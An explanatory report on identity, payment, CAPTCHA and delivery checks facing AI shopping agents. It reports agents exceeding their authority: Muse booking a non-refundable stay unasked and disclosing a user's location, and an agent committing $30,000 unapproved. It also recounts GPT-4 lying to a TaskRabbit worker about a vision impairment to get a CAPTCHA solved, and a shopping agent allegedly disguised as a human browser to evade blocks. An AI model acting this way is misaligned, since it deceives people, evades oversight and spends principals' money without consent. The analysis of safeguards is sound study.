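# Identity, payment and delivery checks between AI agents and physical goods

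## The steps between an online order and a delivered parcel

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing and ordering, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who is legally responsible for its orders. Shopping agents reached a mass market in 2026. Meta launched one, Muse, in September, and OpenAI gave its agents a means of payment in November. The consultancy Bain & Company still puts agents' share of the world's e-commerce transactions at only 0.4%, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

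An AI agent can fill a basket and submit an order in seconds. At several points before the product arrives, a firm or public authority can refuse the order, ask for more information, or record who was involved. Most of these checks are older than AI agents, and their designers assumed that the buyer would be human.

### One laptop, from web page to doorstep

If someone asks an agent to find a laptop for $400 and have it sent to their home, up to five parties will check something along the way.

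| Party | What it checks | What it learns | What it usually does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website operator | Whether the visitor is a person or permitted software; the login | The account and the browsing behaviour | What the owner told the agent |
| Card issuer | Whether the payment fits the cardholder and the account | The cardholder, the merchant and the amount | Which product the money bought |
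| Merchant | Payment, stock and signs of fraud; for some goods, the buyer's purpose | The product, a name, contact details and a delivery address | Whether the named buyer is the real one |
| Carrier | Whether it can deliver to the address; sometimes a signature or an age | Sender, recipient, weight, and the time and place of each scan | Who paid |
| Customs, if the parcel crosses a border | Declared contents, value and origin | Sender, recipient and declared goods | Whether software placed the order |

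The website operator may turn the agent away before payment, as Amazon did to Muse in September 2026. According to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, the retailer objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta has said that the agent can use stored credentials without viewing them. Shopify, whose software runs many independent shops, confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases on its platform, so the laptop order may fail at one shop and succeed at another. For shops that want to admit some agents but not all, Mastercard describes a registry of certified agents that a merchant can query before processing a request.

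Once the shop lets the agent in, the closest working example of the next steps is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released to a limited group of US subscribers in November 2026. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the owner reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the owner authorised. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute for the card details with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant ever holds the real ones.

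The card issuer still evaluates the transaction. It verified the cardholder's identity before opening the account, a duty banks call know your customer (KYC), and must now judge whether this payment is really the cardholder's. That is harder for a card-not-present payment, which is made remotely, so the merchant sees neither the card nor the buyer. Checks can miss fraud or block legitimate purchases, and OpenAI warns businesses that risk systems may flag legitimate agent purchases and decline or cancel them.

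After the owner approves a purchase, the merchant still has to confirm the order, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases*. By then the agent has passed on the shipping address and contact details, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* lists among the information the merchant receives. The merchant has good reason to check them. In the earlier checkout system documented in OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the seller handles refunds and chargebacks (card payments reversed after the cardholder disputes them), so a seller who ships to a fraudster can lose both the goods and the money.

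Merchants do not always know that software is buying from them. Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature purchases from other companies' websites on behalf of Amazon customers. The Decoder's *Amazon's AI shopping tool lists products without seller permission* reports that one stationery seller discovered this only through odd orders from addresses ending in "@buyforme.amazon". The founder of a children's clothing brand received about 16 such orders and fulfilled some of them before she realised where they came from. The customers were genuine, so little harm followed, but these cases suggest that small shops may check little more than the packing slip on a routine order.

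*Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for tying agents to verified users, describes a laptop purchase in six steps, from the user's request to the merchant's agent confirming the order and initiating delivery. That is a sensible place for a paper about software identity to stop, but with physical goods, some of the most useful information is created only after the parcel leaves the warehouse, when a carrier records the actual delivery location and perhaps takes a signature there.

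An order may not involve a customs step. A laptop sold from a domestic warehouse has usually crossed the border earlier, in bulk and under an importer's name, and no customs record connects it with the buyer. If the shop ships from abroad, the parcel needs its own declaration, and duty can push a 400-dollar laptop over the buyer's budget. Agents do not yet handle such details reliably. Alibaba.com gave 13 AI models 107 real merchant tasks, and the best model finished 61.7% of them. PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down* reports that the models failed on landed costs (the full price including freight and duty), return disputes and multi-leg shipping routes.

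### Delegated purchase, human misuse and agents outside their instructions

The laptop is a delegated purchase, meaning that the owner asks for the product and the agent buys it. Such purchases can still go wrong. Visa tested 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, including a laptop purchase. The model had to find out the customer's requirements through conversation and buy nothing if no product suited. Models passed 57.2% of runs. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, because Visa also failed models that bought before asking enough questions. An owner who ends up with a poor laptop mostly has ordinary consumer remedies, such as returning it.

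Human misuse means that a person uses an agent to get something by deceit or something they should not have. Norman Menz, who runs the security company Flare, told a panel that he expects criminals both to hijack other people's agents and to set up their own with stolen identities and card details (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). It is unclear how common this already is. Visa has said that 42.5% of fraud attempts now involve AI, but it attributed the figure to internal monitoring and did not specify its method or geographic scope (TechCentral, *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*). Misuse can also occur without theft, when a buyer pays with their own card, under their own name, for goods they intend to use harmfully.

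In the remaining case, the agent does something its owner did not ask for. A Meta employee reported in an internal post that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. The post was one of more than two dozen behind a Reuters report, which The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Another user said that Muse gave a buyer his location and arranged an evening pickup while handling his listing for a second-hand keyboard. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* cautions that this is his account and that his screenshots do not establish the cause.

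It can be hard to tell whether an agent has stayed within the authority its user delegated. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about a start-up founder who told an agent to secure him a speaking opportunity at Davos. The agent got him a slot for 30,000 dollars, a price he had not approved and could not afford. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* illustrates the general difficulty with someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under 3,000 dollars. That person has approved a budget, but the agent may still accept a non-refundable fare or add insurance without asking again.

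Merchants and banks tend to treat an agent's order the same way whether or not the owner wanted it. According to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, Target's terms count anything an authorised agent buys as authorised by the customer, although normal returns still apply. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that banks reason in much the same way, and names American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. This is partly a matter of who should pay, but it also reflects what a merchant or card issuer can see, since an unwanted order arrives with the same valid card and home address as any other.

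*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) distinguishes authenticity, which concerns who the agent is and whom it represents, from intent, which concerns whether the transaction matches what the principal wanted or permitted. A thief with a stolen card fails on authenticity, and the unwanted Airbnb booking fails on intent. A buyer who orders dangerous goods in their own name passes on both, because the agent is genuine and is doing what its principal wants. Better identity checks on agents will not catch this buyer, and only a supplier that asks what the goods are for has much chance of doing so.

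### Prevention, cost and record

Some checks stop an order outright, such as an issuer's refusal or Amazon's block on Muse. Others only increase the money, time or human effort an order requires. For example, requiring a new fingerprint scan for every purchase is a trivial burden for the owner of one laptop but a serious one for anyone trying to run hundreds of accounts.

A check can also let the order through and leave a record that identifies someone later. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs an "Intent Mandate" containing the instruction and then a "Cart Mandate" approving the particular purchase. For pre-authorised tasks, the agent may generate the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The signatures create an audit trail, so if the laptop turns out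 to be the wrong one, the user and the merchant can compare what the user asked for with what the agent bought.

Attribution means establishing afterwards who was behind an order, which in practice requires combining records held by different parties. The card issuer can identify the cardholder but probably not the device used to place the order, while the carrier knows the delivery address but not who paid. A person who expects investigators to trace them through these records may decide not to order. The records won't deter an agent that has misread its instructions, so in that case they mainly help to settle who bears the loss.

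Many checks serve more than one of these purposes. According to PYMNTS, the Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and also halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

### The chain as a calculation

A simple model shows how weak checks can add up, and where they do not. Let p_i be the probability that an order passes check i. If the checks are independent, so that passing one says nothing about passing another, the order passes all n of them with probability

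p = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n

Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

In an invented example, an order that should be blocked passes four checks with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 6.75% chance that a single attempt passes all four. No single check stops more than 70% of such orders, and together they stop over 93%. With twenty independent attempts, however, the chance that at least one gets through is about 75%.

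The same model also applies to checks that only raise the cost of each attempt. On average a success takes 1/p attempts, here about 15. If each attempt costs 20 dollars (again an invented figure), a success costs about 300 dollars, which is hardly worth spending to steal a 400-dollar laptop that the thief must resell at a discount. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to one dollar, a success costs about 15 dollars. Cheap automation therefore weakens checks that rely on being tedious for the buyer more than checks that use up something scarce on each attempt, such as a new address.

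Honest buyers must pass the same checks. If each of four checks wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate orders it receives, about 8% of legitimate orders fail. A merchant who tightens every check will refuse more of these orders and notice the lost sales fairly soon.

The assumption of independence is questionable, and it can fail in either direction. Within one attempt, the four pass rates above only limit p to between zero and 30%. It reaches 30% if whoever passes the hardest check also passes all the others. Something like this happens when several checks rest on the same fact. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, says in the Kiplinger article that a shopper who has logged in does not have to verify anything again, so whoever controls the account looks like its owner. A human intermediary, meaning any person who lends an identity, an account, an address or physical labour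 to a remote buyer, has a similar effect. One cooperating person with a real name, bank card and address can satisfy the issuer, the merchant and the carrier, so their three checks work almost like a single check.

Passing one check can also make another harder to pass, which moves p towards zero. To satisfy a stolen card's issuer, a thief needs the real cardholder's details, including their address. If the thief then has the parcel delivered elsewhere, the merchant can notice that the two addresses don't match.

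Repeated attempts raise the same problem. Refusals can alert a supplier. If the supplier closes the account after three refusals, and the buyer cannot simply start again under another name, the buyer gets three attempts instead of twenty and the chance of success falls from 75% to about 19%. If the supplier refuses for a fixed reason and the buyer changes nothing, twenty attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But a buyer who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

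In Visa's shopping test, which measured how well models choose products rather than whether they get past checks, every model tried every task three times. If the tries had been independent, each with the average pass rate of 57.2%, all three would have passed 18.7% of the time. The actual figure was 34.2%, because models and tasks differ, so successes and failures cluster. The same would hold for any check whose published pass rate averages over easy and hard cases. Some buyers would get through nearly every time and others almost never, so treating each try as an independent draw at the average rate would overstate how much retrying helps a typical buyer.

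## CAPTCHAs and other tests for telling people from software

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to admit people and stop automated software. Websites place one in front of the actions that bots abuse most, such as opening an account, logging in or checking out. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a set of puzzles for testing AI models, lists ticketing platforms, online shops and login pages as common locations. It also reports that researchers who test web agents tend to leave out sites with CAPTCHAs because the agents get stuck there. Published scores may therefore overstate how well agents can use the web.

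### What the tests measure

The oldest kind of test is a puzzle. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes the history of these puzzles as an arms race. Distorted text worked until software could read it. Websites then asked visitors to pick out certain objects in photographs, and later to play small games that involve rotating things or matching icons. These puzzles test whether a visitor can see and reason well enough to solve them, which was good evidence of being human only while software couldn't solve them.

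Any program can tick an "I am not a robot" checkbox, so the click triggers a score based on the visitor's behaviour, such as pointer movement, and on what the browser reveals about earlier visits. A visitor with a good score gets through, while one with a poor score usually gets a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 has no checkbox. It gives the site a score between 0 and 1, and the site's owner decides what to do about a low one.

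Much of that score depends on signals from the device, including its network address, browser version and stored cookies. With Apple's Private Access Tokens, the device maker also vouches that a request comes from genuine hardware, without revealing whose it is. These signals show whether a device looks ordinary, but not who is operating it. An agent running in its owner's browser uses the owner's network address, cookies and login.

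Phone verification tests whether the visitor can receive a code at a particular number. Anyone who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand numbers, but those are sold too. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the market for the year to July 2025 and found that verifying one fake account cost about $0.26 on average with a US number and nearly $5 with a Japanese one.

None of these tests can shut software out altogether, partly because a site needs a test that nearly all its customers can pass, and a bot's operator can pay someone to pass it. The test also covers only one moment, so a person can tick the box and then hand the browser back to an agent.

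A site can make each attempt slower or more expensive. On average, software needs fewer than two attempts to pass a puzzle it solves 60% of the time, and about 17 to pass one it solves 6% of the time. The owner of a single shopping agent can avoid these repeated attempts by solving the puzzle themselves in half a minute.

### GPT-4 and TaskRabbit, 2023, and reCAPTCHA, 2024

In the best-known story of an AI model getting past a CAPTCHA, the model got a person to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, from March 2023, describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, of whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make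 up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

People often retell this as a machine acting alone, which overstates it. The evaluators set up the task and provided a small amount of money and an account with a language-model service. GPT-4 could not use a browser, so a researcher operated the web pages on its behalf, TaskRabbit's included. The system card also judges the model ineffective at replicating itself without help. The excuse was the model's own, though, and it worked on a person who had already begun to suspect. (Marketplaces where agents hire people directly came later.)

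Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer of ETH Zurich reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their software passed 100% of the image tests in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, compared with 68 to 71% in earlier work. It needed about as many challenges as human visitors did. They also found that reCAPTCHA relied heavily on cookies and browsing history as well as the images.

### Pass rates in 2026

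Most benchmarks give every type of puzzle equal weight, although some types are common and others are rare. *MirrorCAPTCHA*, which Xiangyu Wu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, weights results by how often a visitor would meet each type. It sorts tests from 2,095 websites into 18 categories and has a test set of 1,000 puzzles. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every agent running on browser-use, a common framework for letting a model operate a browser, scored zero on six of the 18 categories. How much this hinders an agent depends on how common those six categories are, which an unweighted average doesn't take into account.

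Two newer tests cover models released in 2026. Zhang and colleagues gave models and people the same 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. The highest-scoring model, at 71.7%, was a small one they had trained on these types of puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types in a simulated setting, then repeated eight of the types with an added check on how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle to stop agents. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* used Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demonstration page. Roundtable builds systems for proving that a user is human, so it has a commercial interest in CAPTCHAs looking weak.

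| Test | Best general-purpose model | Two others |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 20 types | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 69.2% | Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6%; GPT-5.4, 49.4% |
| Song and colleagues, ten types, answer only | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.8%; GPT-5.4, 70.0% |
| Song and colleagues, eight types, answer and process | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45.0% | GPT-5.4, 26.3%; Claude Opus 4.6, 23.8% |
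| Liu and colleagues, 27 new types | GPT-5.2, 5.9% | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.2%; Claude Opus 4.5, 3.0% |
| Roundtable, reCAPTCHA v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56%; GPT-5, 28% |

A model's pass rate on CAPTCHAs depends on both the puzzles and the test's set-up. GPT-5.4 passes 70% of one set of puzzles and 49% of another. On a puzzle called Bingo, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 80 to 90% for leading models, while GPT-5.4, a later model, scored 20% on the version that Zhang and colleagues used. Liu's agents received a list of the page's clickable elements, while Zhang's had only screenshots and had to click the right pixels. Gemini 3.5 Flash still scored 93.5% on Bingo in Zhang's test.

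People solved 94.1% of the puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' set, although that figure comes from just two annotators. On one type, where the visitor picks matching pictures from a grid of nine, people succeeded 65.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 64.0%. A site that relied on this puzzle would refuse about a third of people on their first try and hardly slow the software. Other types still separate people from software fairly well. On one of them, people passed 73.5% of the time and no model passed more than 12.5% of the time.

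Song and colleagues' process check produced the sharpest drop. It accepted an answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with someone working it out on the page. On the same eight types, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. This suggests that websites can now learn more from how a visitor solves a puzzle than from whether they solve it. However, the researchers used their own rules and did not try to reproduce the full bot detection that commercial services run. Models also keep improving, so their weakness in moving a pointer seems unlikely to last.

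The single-digit solve rates for the new designs call for more caution, because Liu and colleagues kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a pilot set and people solved more than 90%. That rule partly explains Gemini 3 Flash's low scores, but it is a weaker explanation for the failures of other companies' models. People solved 98.8% of the final set, taking 31 seconds on average, while models on high reasoning settings could take 16 to 77 minutes on one complex puzzle.

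Liu and colleagues argue that this makes attacks uneconomic, and for GPT-5.2 it does. Its run cost $3,122, or at least $100 per puzzle solved. But the Gemini 3 Flash run cost $6.50, or about 40 cents per puzzle solved if it covered all 519 puzzles in the set. A 3% pass rate is a serious barrier only if the site also limits how often a visitor can retry, which Liu and colleagues recommend.

Roundtable's 60% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts the times the model eventually got through when allowed several challenges. On single challenges, it passed 47.1% of the easiest kind and none of the hardest.

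Passing a checkbox is weaker evidence that an agent can defeat CAPTCHAs than solving a puzzle. In July 2025, users posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent clicking through a checkbox from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Ars Technica noted that the agent had faced only the screening that decides whether to show an image puzzle, not a puzzle itself. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* records the episode as a hazard, with no confirmed harm and no independent verification, and one of the press reports it collects says that attempts to reproduce the behaviour failed. The screenshots also don't show whether the screening failed or Cloudflare recognised the agent and let it in, which is possible because OpenAI signs this agent's traffic.

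### Signed traffic: Web Bot Auth

If puzzles no longer separate people from software reliably, a site can instead ask software to say whose it is. The older ways of doing so are weak. A program can write any name it likes in the field where a browser identifies itself, and network addresses change hands or serve many customers at once. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare's engineers set out in *Forget IPs* (2025), replaces them with a cryptographic signature. It works as follows:

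1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own web domain.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the name of the site it is visiting. It attaches the signature, an expiry time and a pointer to the published key.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
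4. If it does match, the site knows which operator sent the request and applies its own policy. It can admit the agent, restrict it to certain pages or turn it away.

The signature covers the site's name and soon expires, so someone who copies it cannot use it at another shop or a month later. A shop can also hold the operator to account for what its agents do, which it can't do with an anonymous visitor. Visa's scheme for recognising shopping agents builds on the same signatures, which are separate from payment credentials.

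The signature identifies the operator, not the person who gave the instruction, so a fraudster's ChatGPT session carries the same signature as anyone else's. Signing is also voluntary, and operators with bad intentions won't sign, so sites still need the older tests for unsigned traffic. Some critics object that the few companies that filter much of the web's traffic would decide which agents are trustworthy, at the expense of small developers. Supporters point out that the protocol is open and anyone with a domain can publish a key, but a valid signature from an unknown operator gives a cautious shop little reason to admit its agents.

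An honest agent may also have a reason not to sign, because a shop that can recognise it can block it. Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over roughly this issue.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. By Amazon's account in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and Perplexity then restarted it with the agent posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that don't look at Amazon's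 advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity has also argued that an agent has the same permissions as the user who directs it.

The case depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and barred Comet's agent from the site while the case continued. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban, holding that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon was therefore unlikely to succeed under either the federal act or its Californian counterpart, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The court added that a ban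 "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Perplexity may currently send its agent to Amazon, but no court has decided whether a shopping agent must identify itself. The appeals court addressed only who accesses a website when an agent visits it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the facts presented, and one of those facts was that Comet acts at its user's direction. A court might rule differently on an agent that shops for weeks on a standing instruction. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

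The ruling does not require Amazon to admit anyone either. It removed a court order against Perplexity, but Amazon can still use its own technical defences, as it did against Meta's Muse in September. For now, whether agents sign their traffic probably depends more on which shops reward them for it than on the law.

### Personhood credentials

Another proposal is to let people prove that they are people, whatever software they use. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set it out in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office that checks passports, gives each person at most one credential, which is stored on their phone. When a website requests proof, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself, and generates a pseudonym for that site alone. A second account at the same site would have the same pseudonym,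 so the site can detect it. Another site receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't match their records even if they cooperate. An agent's owner could also attach such a proof to the agent, to show that it acts for a real person.

Privacy is the obvious objection, since enrolment means handing over a passport or a body scan. The paper argues that the issuer need not learn where anyone uses the credential, and that websites learn only that the holder is a person. This is a good answer about use but a weaker one about enrolment. In March 2024, for example, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, a project that enrols people by scanning their irises, to stop collecting such data. The order followed complaints that World gave people too little information, took data from minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. World has argued that its system keeps users anonymous.

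The second worry is exclusion. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and others have no suitable phone. If shops required the credential, these people could no longer buy things they can buy today. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence, and keeping other ways to get access for people without a credential. Having several issuers would also prevent any one of them from deciding who counts as a person online, but someone could then collect a credential from each, so the limit would be a handful per person instead of one.

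A credential also can't prove who is using it. Its holder can lend it to an agent or sell it to a stranger, much as people lend bank accounts. Expiry dates and repeated checks make this less convenient but don't prevent it. The main protection is the limit on how many credentials each person can get. When a site bans a pseudonym, the credential behind it can never be used there again, so anyone who wants a thousand accounts has to find hundreds of willing people, which is far more expensive than solving a thousand puzzles. The limit doesn't stop an agent from placing a single order, because that takes only one person willing to share a credential.

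## Why an agent depends on a person's bank account and legal identity

An agent must pay for what it orders, so it normally relies on an account that someone else opened under a name that a bank or payment firm has verified. A CAPTCHA only checks whether a website's visitor is human, but a bank has to know which person or company it is dealing with. Low-value gift cards are among the few ways to pay without a verified name.

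### How a bank identifies a new customer

Under the US Customer Identification Program rule, in force since 2003, a bank must collect a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. Americans normally give a Social Security number, and foreigners may give a passport number. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, also requires place of birth and nationality. Until then, each EU country sets its own list of required information under an older directive.

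The bank must then verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who she is. It can inspect an identity document, compare her details with a credit bureau's records, or both. The US rule does not require a photograph, and it lets the bank finish the check within a reasonable time after opening the account. EU banks must normally finish the check before they start serving the customer.

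Many banks also ask for a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the photograph on the identity document and runs a liveness test, which looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. The customer may have to turn their head, or the software may only analyse the image. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which have applied since October 2023, call for a liveness test whenever a customer signs up remotely without dealing with an employee. An agent can fill in every form before this step, but the face check requires a person.

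The bank also compares the customer's name with sanctions lists, such as the one kept by the US Treasury. Common names produce many false matches, which staff usually resolve by checking other details such as the date of birth.

The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open, and its software flags payments that don't fit the customer's usual activity, such as dozens of transfers from strangers into a student's account. US banks must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. They must also keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, so that long after a parcel has arrived, an investigator can still find out whose account the agent used.

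A paper from the International Monetary Fund, covered in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, warns that fraud models based on human behaviour become ineffective when AI agents initiate payments. It recommends verifying both the agent's identity and the authority its user gave it, an approach known as "know your agent".

### Which firms have to check

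In the US, the identification rule and others very similar to it apply to banks, credit unions, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers. Money transmitters have separate, lighter duties. The EU's list is longer and includes payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges, casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals.

Most retailers are on neither list. A US shop must report cash payments above $10,000 and, like everyone else, obey sanctions law, but it has no general duty to check who is buying a laptop. It relies on the bank's earlier check, usually without seeing the result. In an ordinary purchase, nobody has to link the buyer's verified identity to the goods, which matters little for laptops but more for goods that can cause harm.

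### Why an agent cannot be the customer

The US rule defines a customer as a person who opens an account. Persons include individuals, companies, trusts and other bodies with legal personality, which software lacks. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that expressly deny legal personhood to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but no such law followed. A company formed to hold an agent's assets can be a customer, but the bank will ask which people own and control it.

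An agent's orders can create binding contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The official commentary on UETA treats software as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that act autonomously as well as automatically, and left courts room to adapt.

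Suppose an owner sets a limit of $400 and the agent orders a $900 laptop. If the agent is merely a tool, the owner is probably bound, much as if they had typed the wrong number themselves. English law may also bind the owner, but on different grounds. Pinsent Masons' *Retailers need to respond to the rise of agentic AI in commerce* explains that contracts concluded by AI agents have to rely on the existing law of agency. A purchase then binds the owner only if it falls within the agent's actual authority, meaning what the owner permitted, or its apparent authority, meaning what the shop could reasonably infer from the owner's conduct. The $900 laptop is outside the agent's actual authority, but it may be within its apparent authority, because an owner who hands over a card and a login has given the shop little reason to doubt the order.

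That could change if the shop can see what the owner allowed. Payment schemes that use signed mandates may give the shop proof of those limits, and it would then struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had wider authority. Pinsent Masons also warns that authority may be hard to establish afterwards when agents delegate to other agents. It advises retailers to state in their terms who is liable, as Target has done.

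An owner might instead argue that the purchase was a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trader's software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against the exchange. Since the software did only what it was programmed to do, the court considered what the programmer knew and found no mistake that would undo the contract. It's hard to see how a court would apply this test to a language model, whose developer had no particular purchase in mind.

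In 2024 Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

The owner may struggle to recover the money from the agent's developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for the cost of an unwanted laptop. A consumer in the EU can usually cancel the order within 14 days of delivery, which is simpler, but a business whose agent has ordered too much stock doesn't have this right.

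### What people supplied to agents that ran businesses

The claim that agents depend on people is easiest to test when an agent runs a business. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in the real world, has given agents businesses to run several times. Y Combinator's profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, describes its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

In 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for about a month in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, its developer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase. A second report of the same name (2025) covers the next phase, with newer models and additional machines in New York and London.

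In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by Luna, an agent built on Claude. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the store's legal structure, and etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) covers its finances. Later that month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* covers the café's first two weeks, and the Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) gives later sales figures.

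| | Office shop | San Francisco store | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and accounts supplied | A starting balance and a way to take payments through Venmo | $100,000, a bank account and a corporate card | A starting budget |
| Contracts supplied | Andon Labs acted as wholesaler, without the agent knowing | Andon Labs signed the lease, got the permits and employed the staff | Andon Labs signed the lease and employed the staff |
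| Physical work by people | Restocking and inspecting the machine | Decorating, handling stock, serving customers | Making coffee, serving customers |
| What the agent did | Researched products, set prices, answered customers | Chose stock, set prices and shifts, interviewed about 20 applicants | Recruited two baristas, negotiated with suppliers, ordered stock |
| Financial result | A loss in the first phase, few loss-making weeks by the end of the second | About $40,000 of the budget gone after five months, on revenue of about $20,000 | Over $5,700 in sales by May, with less than $5,000 of the budget left |

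People supplied the legal identity in every case. "We did have to sign the lease," Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the San Francisco store, according to Moneywise. The store belongs to Vendings and Stuff, a company owned by Andon Labs that has the name Claudius chose for its office business. Andon Labs also obtained the store's permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The café's website names an ordinary Swedish limited company, Vectorview AB, as the café's operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

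People also stayed involved in purchases. In the second phase of the office shop, Claudius could browse suppliers' websites but had no way to pay, so a human had to check every purchase. Luna has a card, and *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, lists a bank account among Luna's tools. However, Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases.

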